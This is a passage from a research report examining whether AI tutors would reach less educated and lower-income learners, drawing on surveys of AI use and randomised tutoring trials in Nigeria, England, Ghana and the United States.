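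The number of low-qualified people who use an account is not enough to judge it by. In Switzerland, counting redeemed vouchers would have made the scheme's effect look more than twice as large as it was. Messer and Wolter point out that when a government launches a scheme for everyone at once, there is no control group to show how many users would have trained anyway. This problem applies to both of these accounts.

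### Free tutoring that pupils had to ask for

The free tutoring that Robinson and colleagues studied resembles an AI tutor more than a voucher does. In spring 2021, Aspire Public Schools, a network of schools in California, gave its 7,000 middle and high school students unlimited access to human tutors by text chat. Students could ask for help in any core subject from a phone or laptop, but only 19% ever used the service without further encouragement.

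Poorer students at Aspire were about as likely to take up the offer as better-off ones. Among students whom the researchers sent no reminders, 18.8% of those eligible for free or cheap school lunches, the usual American marker of low family income, logged on at least once, compared with 18.3% of the rest, according to Robinson and colleagues. Girls used it more than boys (23.1% against 14.8%). The other large difference was between students doing well in class and students who were failing. About three quarters of Aspire's students were eligible for the lunches, so the comparison covers a fairly narrow range of incomes and cannot show how students in a wealthy suburb would have responded.

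Family income did matter in an experiment in Bangladesh. *Lowering Barriers to Remote Education in Bangladesh* (2023) tested whether a subsidy and information for parents would get families to use a learning app. Together they raised use slightly, and only among richer households. The information also led parents, especially richer ones, to spend more on private tutors. So low income may deter some people from using a free tool, but the Aspire result suggests that poor results at school can be enough to deter them. That fits the Matthew effect, and it is a problem for tools meant to help people who did badly at school.

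Robinson and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of reminders with 4,763 of the students. Messages to students alone had no effect. Messages to parents alone raised the share of students who used the tutoring by 5.7 percentage points, and messages to both raised it by 8.6 points. Brookings' *The good and bad of virtual on-demand tutoring* reports that messaging both raised use by 14 points among students who had failed a course, making them as likely to log on as their classmates. But even when parents and students both got messages, only about a quarter of the students ever logged on.

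Some school systems have reported use of on-demand tutoring below 2 percent, according to The Hechinger Report's *Schools keep buying online drop-in tutoring. The research doesn't support it*. Pupils who do log on once may not attend regularly. *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning* (Oreopoulos, Dong and Low, 2026) reports that in a trial of virtual tutoring combined with practice software, take-up rose to 83% but weekly attendance stayed below half because pupils came only now and then.

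### What an AI tutor could change

An AI tutor has some advantages over all of these. A MOOC begins at the level its lecturer chose, in the lecturer's language, and a learner who gets lost in the second week can only replay the video. An AI tutor can go back to fractions, switch to Bengali, or start from the spreadsheet the learner has open. This should help people who cannot find a suitable course or lack the background for one. The tutor's privacy may matter less. The text chat at Aspire also spared students much of the embarrassment of asking in class, but few of them used it.

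People who already use a chatbot for other things can start learning from it without enrolling in a course. MOOCs and vouchers had no equivalent, and they left out people who didn't want to take a course. If AI tutors reach adults whom earlier schemes missed, it will probably be because those adults were already using a chatbot.

*The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the effect of adding a chatbot to a free online programming course with learners in 146 countries. A random 60% of the 5,831 active learners got access to GPT-4 through a chat window, with instructions that discouraged it from handing over solutions. Only 14.2% of those offered the chatbot used it before the exam, although all of them had received an email about it. Exam participation was 44.1% among those offered the chatbot and 48.4% among the others. Those who used it scored an estimated 6.8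 percentage points higher on the exam than they otherwise would have, but this estimate relies on statistical adjustment because they had chosen to use it.

GPT-4 was much weaker than today's models. A better model would probably help its users more, but it is less clear that it would attract more users. Six in seven of these learners never tried the chatbot, so the quality of its answers cannot have put them off.

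In the same trial, exam participation among learners from the least developed countries was 14.8 percentage points higher in the group offered the chatbot. This is hopeful but uncertain, because there were only 180 of these learners and the difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons the researchers made. Use of the chatbot also can't explain the whole difference. Only 14.4% of those offered it used it, so even if every one of them took the exam purely because of the chatbot, participation would have risen by 14.4 points. Either the offer encouraged people who never opened the chatbot, or much of the difference is chance.

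An AI tutor does little about employers' choices and the demands of the job, and it also lacks some features of the older schemes. The Swiss voucher came in a signed letter and expired in July, and a MOOC offered a certificate at the end, whereas a free tutor will still be available next month. Software can send reminders at almost no cost, but at Aspire the messages sent only to students had no effect. The messages that worked also went to a parent, and few adults have anyone in a similar role except, sometimes, a manager.

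## Surveys and usage records of who uses AI and who is trained in it

Among people whom courses and vouchers missed, AI tutors are most likely to reach those who already use a chatbot. Surveys find large differences in who uses chatbots.

### Use by income and education

The most quoted figures are American. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reported that 77% of adults in households with incomes of $150,000 or more had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42% of those in households below $25,000. The figures come from a U.S. Census Bureau survey that the Bureau calls experimental. The Bureau collected the answers in June 2025 from a sample of about 30,000 households and released the results in April 2026 (*New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey*, 2026).

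The 77% overstates personal use because the question was about the whole household. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* correctly describes the figures as the share of adults who said that they or someone they live with had used AI. An adult who has never used a chatbot is therefore counted if a child in the home has used one for homework. This may be why adults aged 40 to 54, many of whom live with teenagers, reported more use (65.2%) than those aged 25 to 39 (62.6%). Asking about the household probably also exaggerates the gap by income, since a household with two earners has more income and more people who might use AI than a person living alone.

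USAFacts puts AI use in the poorest households at 40.2% rather than 42%. The share of people reporting household use was 29.6% among those who did not finish high school, 46.1% among those who finished only high school, and 74.9% among those with a bachelor's degree. Men reported household use more often than women (61.7% against 52.4%). Unemployed people, who are the most likely to need a new occupation, were less likely to live with an AI user than employed people (44.1% against 66.7%).

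Because income and education overlap, Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, tried to separate them using the individual responses. Before adjustment, people with a bachelor's degree were 29 percentage points more likely to report AI use than people who had never been to college. Among people alike in age, income, sex, race and whether they worked from home, the difference was about 15 points. Income also predicted whether a household used AI. Among households that did, the number of different uses had little to do with income but was still related to education. The weak link with income makes sense because basic chatbots are free.

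The Pew Research Center, which is funded mostly by the Pew Charitable Trusts, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Among lower-income adults, 41% said they used chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults. The age gap was larger, with 66% of adults under 30 saying they used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over.

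These results support both sides of the argument about tutors. Two in five lower-income Americans use chatbots, a larger share than the 34% of the lowest-paid quarter of workers who took a job-related course in the OECD's survey (although the two surveys define their groups differently and cover different countries). But chatbot use was not spread much more evenly than course-taking. The upper-income group was 1.6 times as likely as the lower-income group to use chatbots, and the highest-paid quarter of workers was 1.7 times as likely as the lowest-paid to take a course.

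Gottfried and colleagues asked people who did not use chatbots about five possible reasons, and six in ten said lack of interest was a major one. Fewer than a third said not knowing how to use them was a major reason. Fewer than one in five gave fear of judgment as a reason, so the privacy of an AI tutor would remove an obstacle that few of them report. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. They resemble the half of adults in the OECD survey who neither trained nor wanted to. Lack of awareness may matter more for poorer people, since 20% of lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income adults. But these people make up only about a third of the lower-income adults who did not use chatbots.

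### Use at work

The gaps are wider at work. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports answers to the AI questions in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's November 2025 survey of American consumers. In the previous year, 39% of employed people had used AI tools in their job. The share was 58.7% among college graduates and 22.9% among other workers, and it rose from 15.9% of workers earning under $50,000 to 66.3% of those earning over $200,000.

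Occupation probably accounts for much of this. In an August 2025 Gallup survey, 76% of employees in technology used AI in their role at least a few times a year, compared with 58% in finance, 38% in manufacturing and 33% in retail. In an Ipsos poll for Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group that expects AI to deepen inequality, 54% of white-collar workers and 21% of blue-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly (*AI at Work*, 2026).

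The ratio in the table is the first percentage divided by the second. As with courses, if the two groups took up a tutor in these proportions, the tutor would have to help users in the second group that many times as much as users in the first to keep the gap from growing.

| Who used AI | First group | Second group | Gap | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in the household, past two months: income of $150,000 or more, and under $25,000 | 77% | 40% | 37 points | 1.9 | USAFacts |
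| The person, at all: upper and lower income | 66% | 41% | 25 points | 1.6 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| The person, at work in the past year: graduates and non-graduates | 59% | 23% | 36 points | 2.6 | Liberty Street Economics |
| The person, at work in the past year: pay over $200,000, and under $50,000 | 66% | 16% | 50 points | 4.2 | Liberty Street Economics |
| The person, every day: high and low earners, US and UK | over 60% | 16% | over 44 points | over 3.8 | Bailey, from a Financial Times poll |

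None of these surveys measured learning. Someone who asks a chatbot to reword a customer email counts as a user, and so does someone who spends an hour a night learning bookkeeping with it. The figures show who could most easily start learning from AI, but fewer people actually do so.

### People in the same job in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed many Danish workers in each of 11 occupations, which makes it possible to test whether occupation alone explains who uses AI. ChatGPT can do some of the tasks in all 11 occupations, which include accountants, office clerks, journalists and teachers. The University of Chicago funded the study, according to its data record. Statistics Denmark helped run the survey, which involved 100,000 workers according to an account in IZA World of Labor. The published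 analysis covers 18,000 of them. The researchers linked the answers to government records of what each person earned before ChatGPT existed, so they did not have to rely on workers' memory.

Half of the workers had used ChatGPT by the end of its first year. The share ranged from 79% among software developers to 34% among financial advisers. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used it for work. An early version of the results put the gap at 20 points. The gap remained among colleagues in the same workplace who did similar tasks, so differences in job and employer cannot explain all of it.

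Younger and less experienced workers used ChatGPT more, which is encouraging for those who hope AI will help junior staff catch up. But users already earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT arrived, even though they had spent less time in their jobs. A later comparison of the two groups' pay would therefore show a difference that ChatGPT had not caused.

In an experiment within their survey, Humlum and Vestergaard also told some workers how useful experts thought ChatGPT would be for their job tasks. According to Ford and Ford, this changed workers' beliefs about ChatGPT but had little effect on whether they used it. Many workers who thought it would save them time still had no plans to use it in the following two weeks. Humlum told SHRM, an association of human resources managers, that lack of training was the biggest barrier to use, and other workers faced restrictions from their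 employers. Publicity about AI may therefore do little to increase its use, just as publicity about adult courses has done little to increase participation.

Employers seem to have more influence. The two economists surveyed Danish workers again in late 2024 and found that employers' encouragement and training raised chatbot use and narrowed the gaps between demographic groups. Firms choose whether to encourage AI, so some of the difference may come from the kind of firm that does. According to Bailey, Google reported a larger effect in Britain, where a single training session tripled daily AI use among women. Google sells AI and has a reason to publicise such a result, and daily use could still be low after tripling. Still, both findings suggest that part of the gap between men and women comes from how workplaces introduce AI, which managers can change.

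### Who gets trained

In the New York Fed's survey, 15.9% of employed people in the US said their employer offered AI training, while 38% said such training was important to them. The survey also found that 37% worked somewhere that provided no AI tools and 11% had an employer that prohibited them. People without a college degree used AI least and were least likely to have access to training.

The New York Fed's researchers asked workers without access to AI training how much of their salary they would give up for an identical job with extensive training. The average answer was 11.4%, but 61% of them would give up nothing. Workers without a degree, younger workers and people new to their job would give up significantly more. The question was hypothetical, and few people ever have to make such a trade, but the answers suggest that at least some less educated workers want to learn about AI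 and have an employer who doesn't teach it. This group is the best prospect for a free AI tutor because its members already have a reason to use one, though it may not be large. Among workers who did not think AI training was important, nearly half said one reason was that they did not expect to use AI in their jobs.

Access to training may also be shrinking. Jobs for the Future, an employment and education non-profit, found in late 2025 that 36% of American workers said they had the training and resources they needed to use AI in their jobs, down from 45% a year earlier (The National CIO Review's *Workers Grow More Uneasy About AI as Employer Support Declines*). Canadian HR Reporter's *AI use is up, but worker training is falling behind* (2026) reports that PwC, a consultancy that sells services in this area, found a fall from 59% to 51% across 48 countries and regions when it asked about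 learning resources in general. The figure was below 40% for workers with less scarce skills. Some of the fall may come from higher expectations, since a worker who felt prepared to use a chatbot in 2024 may feel less prepared for newer, more capable tools even if the employer's courses are the same.

Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), a survey of more than 17,000 workers funded by Jobs for the Future and the Families and Workers Fund, finds that 41% of workers have a "quality job". The share is 52% among employees who use AI at least weekly and 32% among those who never use it. The study defines a quality job by fair pay and benefits, a safe and respectful workplace, chances to grow, a voice in decisions and a sustainable schedule. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports from the same study that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly. Together,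 these figures imply that roughly 36% of people in quality jobs use AI at least weekly, compared with 23% of people in other jobs.

Using AI may help people get better jobs, but judging by the Danish pay records, it seems more likely so far that having a better job leads people to use AI. The definition of a quality job also includes chances to build skills, and employers who offer those are more likely to offer AI tools and training. In the study's first edition, in 2025, Gallup found that employers' training and development of all kinds went mostly to people with more education and to staff of larger organisations. More than 11,000 people have answered in both years, so researchers could check whether those who took up AI in the first year were more likely to move into a quality job by the second.

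### People the surveys miss

Every figure so far comes from people who agreed to answer questions. In 2025 Aaron Lim, who studies AI inequality among young adults in Singapore, found higher-income people eager to tell him what they had discovered with AI. He struggled to recruit lower-income people, even after four months of working through social workers. Many of them did not use AI and felt they knew too little about it to take part, as he and three colleagues write in a Straits Times article from 2026, *The Singaporean workers who feel AI has nothing to do with them*.

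If people who don't use AI are less willing to take part in a study of it, the study will overestimate the share of people who use it, and the error will be largest in groups with many non-users. Suppose that 80% of a high-income group and 30% of a low-income group use AI, and that users are twice as likely as non-users to answer a survey. The survey would then find 89% and 46%, a ratio of 1.9 instead of the true 2.7. Giving more weight to the answers of low-income people, as pollsters usually do when too few of them respond, would not correct this, because AI users would still be overrepresented among the low-income people who answered.

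The bias is probably smaller in the Census and New York Fed surveys, because they cover many subjects and people do not skip them over AI in particular. It may still be present, since the Census survey is online and Ford and Ford had 7,485 responses from a sample of about 30,000 households. People who find reading or using a computer difficult are unlikely to fill in a long online form or to use a chatbot much. The real gaps may therefore be somewhat wider than the published ones.

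Lim and his colleagues think that people in low-paid work have sensible reasons for staying away from AI. Delivery riders and shop assistants rarely encounter it at work, are less likely to have a laptop to experiment on, and do not face an immediate threat to their jobs. The researchers worry more about workers who later want to become supervisors, or need less physical work as they age, and find that the better job requires AI skills other applicants have spent years building. Singapore is giving eligible citizens up to six months of free access to premium AI tools, but this does not give delivery riders a reason to use them.

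### Equal use among people already on a course

One recent study seems to contradict all this. *Understanding Generative AI Use in Programming MOOCs* (Lepp, 2027), a paper for a February 2027 conference, reports a survey of people taking two free online programming courses in Estonia during the 2025–26 academic year. In the shorter course, 75.9% of the 187 respondents had used AI tools, and in the longer one, 82.4% of 182 had. There were no statistically significant differences by sex, age, education or programming experience. In the shorter course, 73% of respondents with only basic or secondary schooling had used AI, compared with 78% of those with higher education. In the longer course, the figures were 83% and 82%.

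Selection can produce this result even if the gap among all adults is large. Suppose half of graduates and a fifth of non-graduates are keen on computers, and that 80% of keen people and 30% of others use AI, whatever their education. Among all adults, 55% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates would then use AI, a gap of 15 points. If only keen people sign up for a programming course, 80% of both groups on the course will use AI, and the gap will be zero. The non-graduates who sign up are less typical of their group than the graduates are of theirs. In the Estonian courses, more than 60% of respondents had higher education. The course also gives everyone the same reason to use AI, since they all have code to fix each week. Debugging was the most common use in both courses.

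The samples are also small. The results from the shorter course are compatible with an education gap of up to about 17 points, but probably not with one as wide as the 29-point gap between American college graduates and people who never went to college.

Lepp's finding is still useful to programme designers because it suggests that once less educated adults enrol in a course that gives them tasks to do with AI tools, they may use the tools as readily as anyone else. Most of the gap would then come from who enrols, as it did among adults on the Harvard and MIT courses. More than 70% of the people who enrolled in these Estonian courses were women, which is a reason not to treat the gap between men and women as fixed.

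### Are the gaps closing?

The size of the gender gap depends on whether we count everyone who has used AI or only people who use it often. In 2024, American men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots. By February 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women used them. Gottfried and colleagues regard the gap as closed, although Pew changed the wording of its question between the surveys. But 27% of men used a chatbot every day, compared with 20% of women. People in their thirties and forties had also caught up with people under 30 in overall use.

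The gap in AI use by education was still growing in 2025. Among Americans with a high school education or less, the share who used AI for personal purposes rose from 39% in April to 50% in November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which draws on NORC's own national survey panel. Among graduates, it rose from 59% to 78%. The gap grew from 20 to 28 percentage points, although the ratio between the groups stayed at about 1.5.

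This gap in who has tried AI at all will probably narrow within a few years, unless most of the people who say they are not interested stay uninterested. If 78% of graduates already use AI, their share can rise by at most 22 points, while the share of less educated people can rise by 50 points. The gap between men and women may have closed for a similar reason, since women's use had more room to grow. Humlum has said that the Danish results describe ChatGPT's first year and that the inequalities could narrow or widen.

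Frequent use is still much less common, and gaps in it have plenty of room to grow. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of American workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work by March 2026. Of these, 30% had not used it in the previous week, and only 24%, or about 13% of all workers, had used it every day. Gallup's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp) also put daily use at 13% in February, when half of employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year.

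In the same Census survey, 75% of graduates who used AI at work had done so in the previous week, compared with 59% of users with a high school diploma or less. Applied to the New York Fed's figures, these rates imply that roughly 44% of graduates and 14% of other workers use AI at work in a given week, a ratio of 3.2, compared with 2.6 for any use at work. This is only a rough estimate, because the two surveys asked different questions. Among people who used AI at work, 30% of men and 17% of women used it every day.

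Using AI well is rarer still, and harder to measure in a survey. A survey by Google and the pollster Ipsos found that 40% of American workers use AI at work at least casually, but only 5% are "AI fluent", which it defined as having redesigned or reorganised significant parts of their work around AI, according to Fortune (2026). Google sells AI, so it has an interest in a definition that most workers don't meet. The definition also favours people with control over their own work, since a cashier, for example, can't reorganise the checkout. In Singapore, less educated young workers also reported using fewer techniques that improve a chatbot's answers, such as giving it examples.

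In the New York Fed's 2026 survey of businesses in its region, more than 60% of service firms used AI, up from 40% a year earlier, but only a small share of workers at these firms tended to use it (Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026)).

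## School trials in which AI tutoring was part of the timetable

When a school puts an AI tutor on the timetable, richer and poorer pupils use it about equally, so the effect on the gap depends on which group gains more from the same sessions. Pupils don't have to choose to take part, which is the stage at which free courses, vouchers and on-demand tutoring lost most of the people who had done badly at school. The results therefore apply to adults only where someone, such as an employer or a college, has already got them to attend.

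In the Khanmigo trial that *One Click Away* describes, pupils had scheduled daily practice sessions but chose whether to ask the tutor for help. In the trials that follow, tutoring was mostly built into the sessions.

### Nigeria: everyone gained, and stronger pupils gained more

In June and July 2024 a World Bank team ran after-school English sessions at nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, all of which had computer labs. Pupils aged about 15 could attend twice a week for six weeks. They worked in pairs at a computer, using Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Each 90-minute session covered one topic from the English curriculum. The teacher provided an opening prompt instructing the chatbot to act as a tutor and not just give answers, then walked round the room to keep the pairs on task.

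De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, randomly offered 657 pupils who had volunteered a place in after-school AI tutoring sessions, while a control group of 671 volunteers had only their normal lessons. On a pencil-and-paper test at the end, pupils offered a place scored 0.31 SD higher than the control group. This is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes all pupils offered a place, who attended 72% of the sessions on average. The test covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and the effect on English alone was 0.24 SD. Pupils offered a place also scored 0.21 SD higher on the school's own English exam, which covered more material than the sessions. Pupils took both exams without a chatbot, so these are gains in unassisted performance.

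Pupils of all kinds gained on average, but some gained much more. The table shows the gains that the researchers' estimates imply for different pupils. The family background index combines the parents' education, internet access, space to study at home, and possessions such as phones and computers.

| Pupil | Implied gain on the final test |
|---|---|
| Earlier exam result 1 SD above average | 0.46 SD |
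| Earlier exam result 1 SD below average | 0.16 SD |
| Family background 1 point above average on the index | 0.42 SD |
| Family background 1 point below average on the index | 0.19 SD |
| Girl | 0.38 SD |
| Boy | −0.04 SD |

So pupils who were already doing well pulled further ahead of struggling pupils, by about 0.3 SD in six weeks. This is the Matthew effect again, but differences in who signed up cannot explain it here, because the estimates compare each kind of pupil with similar pupils in the control group.

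Attendance also explains very little of the difference. Pupils from better-off families attended slightly more often, by roughly a quarter of a session for each point on the index. Each extra session was worth about 0.03 SD, so the extra attendance accounts for less than 0.01 SD of the 0.11 SD difference per point. Better-off pupils must have learned more per session. De Simone and colleagues suggest a reason, based on anecdotal evidence: for many of the poorer pupils, the sessions were among the first times they had used a computer. Working in pairs may also have mattered, since the partner who was more used to a keyboard may have done most of the typing.

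The result for girls needs more caution. Nearly four fifths of the pupils tested were girls, so the estimate for boys is very imprecise, and De Simone and colleagues warn that one girls-only school, which had been doing worse than the others, influenced the comparison. If the difference is real, the tutoring narrowed a gap, because the girls had started behind.

The overall effect is less certain than the 0.31 SD estimate suggests. More than a third of the pupils with a place, and half of the control group, never took the final test. Allowing for this uneven drop-out, the researchers put the effect between 0.26 and 0.33 SD, which is reassuring, but leaving out the largest school cuts it to 0.16 SD. The pupils with a place could also attend up to 18 extra hours of supervised English, and the control group had none, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the extra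 time and the teachers. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the teachers' presence alone produced the gain, because tutoring in large groups usually does little, but they would like a future trial to include sessions with a teacher and no AI.

They also project that a full school year of sessions would add between 1.2 and 2.2 SD, depending on attendance. Gains of that size would be in the range of Bloom's two standard deviations, while larger trials of human tutoring have found far smaller effects. The projection assumes that students learn as much from the seventieth session as from the tenth.

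The World Bank published the trial's data and code in December 2025, along with a revised version of the paper. The abstract in the *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025) gives the same effects as the May version, including larger gains for girls and for pupils with better earlier results. Neither abstract gives the difference by family background, which matters most here. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reviewed *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* for the World Bank, reran the code and reproduced every results table and figure. Their check confirms that the numbers follow from the data, but it does not deal with the drop-out or the extra hours.

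About 48% of eligible pupils in the Nigerian trial did not volunteer. They had done slightly better than the volunteers in the most recent exam and slightly worse in the one before, so the volunteers were not obviously more motivated or more able, but the researchers had no information about the families of those who did not volunteer. A comparable programme for adults might be a six-week evening course in a library computer room. Some of those adults would also be new to computers, and the Nigerian results suggest that they would gain, but less than classmates who already use them. Pupils in Nigeria seem to have learned little in the first few sessions, while they got used to the software. Teaching people to use the computer before the course begins might therefore do more to narrow the gap than a better tutor would.

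### England: a trial too small to show who gains most

Medly is an AI tutoring platform for GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Medly with pupils aged 13 to 15 who were revising biology, chemistry or physics. Medly commissioned and paid for the evaluation. Half of the pupils did one Medly activity of about 30 minutes each week for four weeks. The other half spent the same time revising the same topic in any other way they liked, which in some classes included using other revision software. This is a tougher comparison than the Nigerian one because both groups had equal time to study.

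Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 644 took the last one. After adjustment for first-test scores, pupils assigned to Medly averaged 13.95 out of 35 and the control group averaged 11.39. The difference of 2.56 marks is 0.33 SD, which is a lot for two hours of revision. The true effect may well be smaller. A third of the control group dropped out, compared with 28% of the Medly group. The researchers designed the test to match the topics pupils had revised. An AI marked the papers and class teachers checked the marks, but nobody marked the papers blind.

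Harrison and colleagues also compared pupils eligible for free school meals with everyone else, using eligibility as a stand-in for the Pupil Premium (extra funding that schools in England receive for disadvantaged pupils). The estimated effect was 0.28 SD for disadvantaged pupils and 0.35 SD for the rest. They report "no evidence of differential impact" in the abstract and treat the separate estimates as exploratory. The published figures show that the trial cannot establish that Medly helps both groups equally, though a school leader who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that it does.

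Harrison and colleagues put the difference between the two groups' gains at 0.57 marks, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that would fit the data) of −2.25 to 3.39. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error (the typical amount by which the estimate would vary if the trial were repeated with other pupils) is about 1.44 marks. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. For the difference between Medly's two groups, that is about 4.0 marks, which is larger than Medly's whole effect of 2.56 marks.

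The table shows what differences of various sizes would have meant for the pupils. It assumes an overall gain of 2.56 marks and that 22% of pupils in the sample are disadvantaged, the share implied by the widths of the published intervals. The last column gives the number of pupils who would have to finish a similar trial for it to have an 80% chance of detecting each difference.

| True difference between the groups' gains | Gain for disadvantaged pupils | Gain for other pupils | Chance that the trial would detect it | Pupils needed |
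|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 marks (the estimate) | 2.1 marks | 2.7 marks | 7% | 32,000 |
| 1.28 marks (half the overall effect) | 1.6 marks | 2.8 marks | 14% | 6,400 |
| 2.56 marks (the same as the overall effect) | 0.6 marks | 3.1 marks | 43% | 1,600 |
| 3.28 marks | 0 | 3.3 marks | 62% | 1,000 |
| 4.03 marks | −0.6 marks | 3.4 marks | 80% | 640 |

If Medly had raised other pupils' scores by 3.3 marks and done nothing for disadvantaged pupils, the trial would have failed to detect the difference more than a third of the time. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if Medly left disadvantaged pupils worse off than ordinary revision would have.

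The interval in the English trial runs from about 0.3 SD in one direction to 0.4 SD in the other, so "no evidence of a difference" does not show that the groups benefited equally. Harrison and colleagues do not specify which group the 0.57 favours, though the separate estimates suggest the better-off one. In Nigeria, the gains of pupils one point above and one point below the average family background differed by 0.23 SD, which is well within that range. The two trials' results could therefore reflect the same pattern or opposite ones.

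The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the Nigerian subgroup results. They are only just statistically significant, and the interval for the difference by family background runs from about 0.02 to 0.21 SD per point on the index. Small trials produce a significant subgroup difference mostly when chance has exaggerated it, so the true difference is probably smaller than the published one, though its direction seems more reliable.

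Larger trials are under way, but they are still smaller than the table calls for. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind trial in which 1,763 pupils at 12 schools learned mathematics with a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini chatbot. Eedi, the British company that worked with Google on the LearnLM trial, has started a second one with 1,525 pupils, according to its *Launched*. That trial has four arms, so a comparison of any two would involve only about 760 pupils. Pooling smaller trials is more realistic. Ten trials the size of Medly's could together detect a difference of about 1.3 marks if each published its difference between disadvantaged and other pupils. Harrison and colleagues recommend repeated small trials partly for a similar reason, but mainly out of concern that the software changes faster than a large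 trial can finish.

### Trials that report only an average

Pooling works only if researchers publish results by background, and some of the best-known trials give a single average for everyone.

Rori is a free mathematics tutor built by Rising Academies, a network of schools. It works through WhatsApp, so pupils need only a basic phone and a weak connection. It is more structured than a general chatbot, with over 500 short lessons that each combine an explanation with practice questions. According to Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation*, Rori gives a hint when a pupil gets something wrong and shows the worked solution only if the pupil is still stuck. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024), pupils in grades 3 to 9 at the network's schools in Ghana used Rori for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall. The control group had the same mathematics lessons and an ordinary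 study hall.

Over eight months, scores grew faster among pupils who used Rori, with an effect size of 0.36, according to Rising Academies' *Oxford and J-PAL researchers see strong early results for Rising's AI tutor*. That article reports 1,000 pupils in 11 schools, but one version of the study's abstract reports about 500. The researchers compared similar schools, and with so few of them, a good head teacher or a bad term at one school could shift the result. The researchers advise caution because the results cover only the first year, and they estimate that each extra pupil costs about $5 (*Effective and scalable math support*).

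The published summaries don't cover whether poorer pupils, or pupils who had fallen behind, gained more or less from Rori. If the tutor works in schools that serve poor families and costs $5 a pupil, it could still bring those pupils closer to richer pupils elsewhere, even if it widened differences within each school. That depends on whether it works outside the network that built it. *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings*, from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes a plan to test this in 24 schools, including government schools and other low-cost private schools.

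Of these tools, Rori seems the most usable for an adult with weak arithmetic and no laptop. But its pupils had an hour a week set aside for it and were handed a phone to use. A cleaner who installs it on her own phone has no set time for it and no one expecting her to use it.

The LearnLM trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, also reports its main results only as averages. Pupils did mathematics on Eedi's platform for about an hour a week in class. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform automatically offered help. Some pupils saw a pre-written hint, and others chatted with a human tutor or with the AI under a tutor's supervision. After a hint, 65% got the question right at the second attempt, compared with 91% after a chat with a human and 93% after a chat with the supervised AI.

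The first question of the next unit is a better test of learning, because pupils answered it without help. They succeeded 56% of the time after hints, 61% after human tutoring and 66% after supervised AI tutoring. The advantage of AI over human tutors could plausibly be anything from −1 to 12 percentage points. The share of pupils on free meals ranged from 12% to 26% across the trial's five schools, but a sample of 165 is far too small to compare those pupils with the rest.

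The tutors' corrections are a better guide to who might struggle with an unsupervised version. In 44% of the messages they changed, they adjusted the pace, usually because the model kept asking questions after the pupil had run out of patience. One tutor recalled pupils who got frustrated and "lost complete interest in the question". Adults learning alone don't have a teacher nearby when this happens, as pupils in class do, and those who disliked school are probably quicker to quit.

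Eedi reports in *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* that among 1,192 pupils in British trials, those with the lowest starting scores made the largest gains, of about 0.4 SD. This result is not from the LearnLM trial, and it comes from a company promoting its product. It also means little unless those pupils are compared with equally low scorers who did not use the platform, because some pupils score badly on a first test through illness or bad luck and tend to improve on the next one anyway.

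### AI that advises the human tutor

An AI model can also help the human tutor, as Tutor CoPilot does in online tutoring. While chatting with a pupil, the tutor can press a button for suggested replies, choose an approach such as simplifying the problem or offering an example, and edit the suggestion before sending it.

J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* summarises a randomised trial of an AI tool for tutors in spring 2024. Researchers gave the tool to 388 of the 783 tutors who taught mathematics online during the school day to 1,013 pupils at nine schools in the American South. The schools received federal money for pupils from low-income families, and only pupils in grades 3 to 6 who were below grade level were eligible. Each lesson ended with a short test of whether pupils had mastered the topic.

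| Pupils taught by | Passed with ordinary tutoring | Passed when the tutor had AI advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tutors | 62% | 66% | 4 points |
| Lower-rated tutors | 56% | 65% | 9 points |
| Less experienced tutors | 61% | 68% | 7 points |

Without the AI, pupils of lower-rated tutors were 6 points behind the average, and with it they were 1 point behind. Tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their thinking, while tutors without it more often gave away the method or offered general encouragement. Weaker tutors appear to have picked up from the AI some of what better tutors already did, which would also explain why the better tutors gained less from it.

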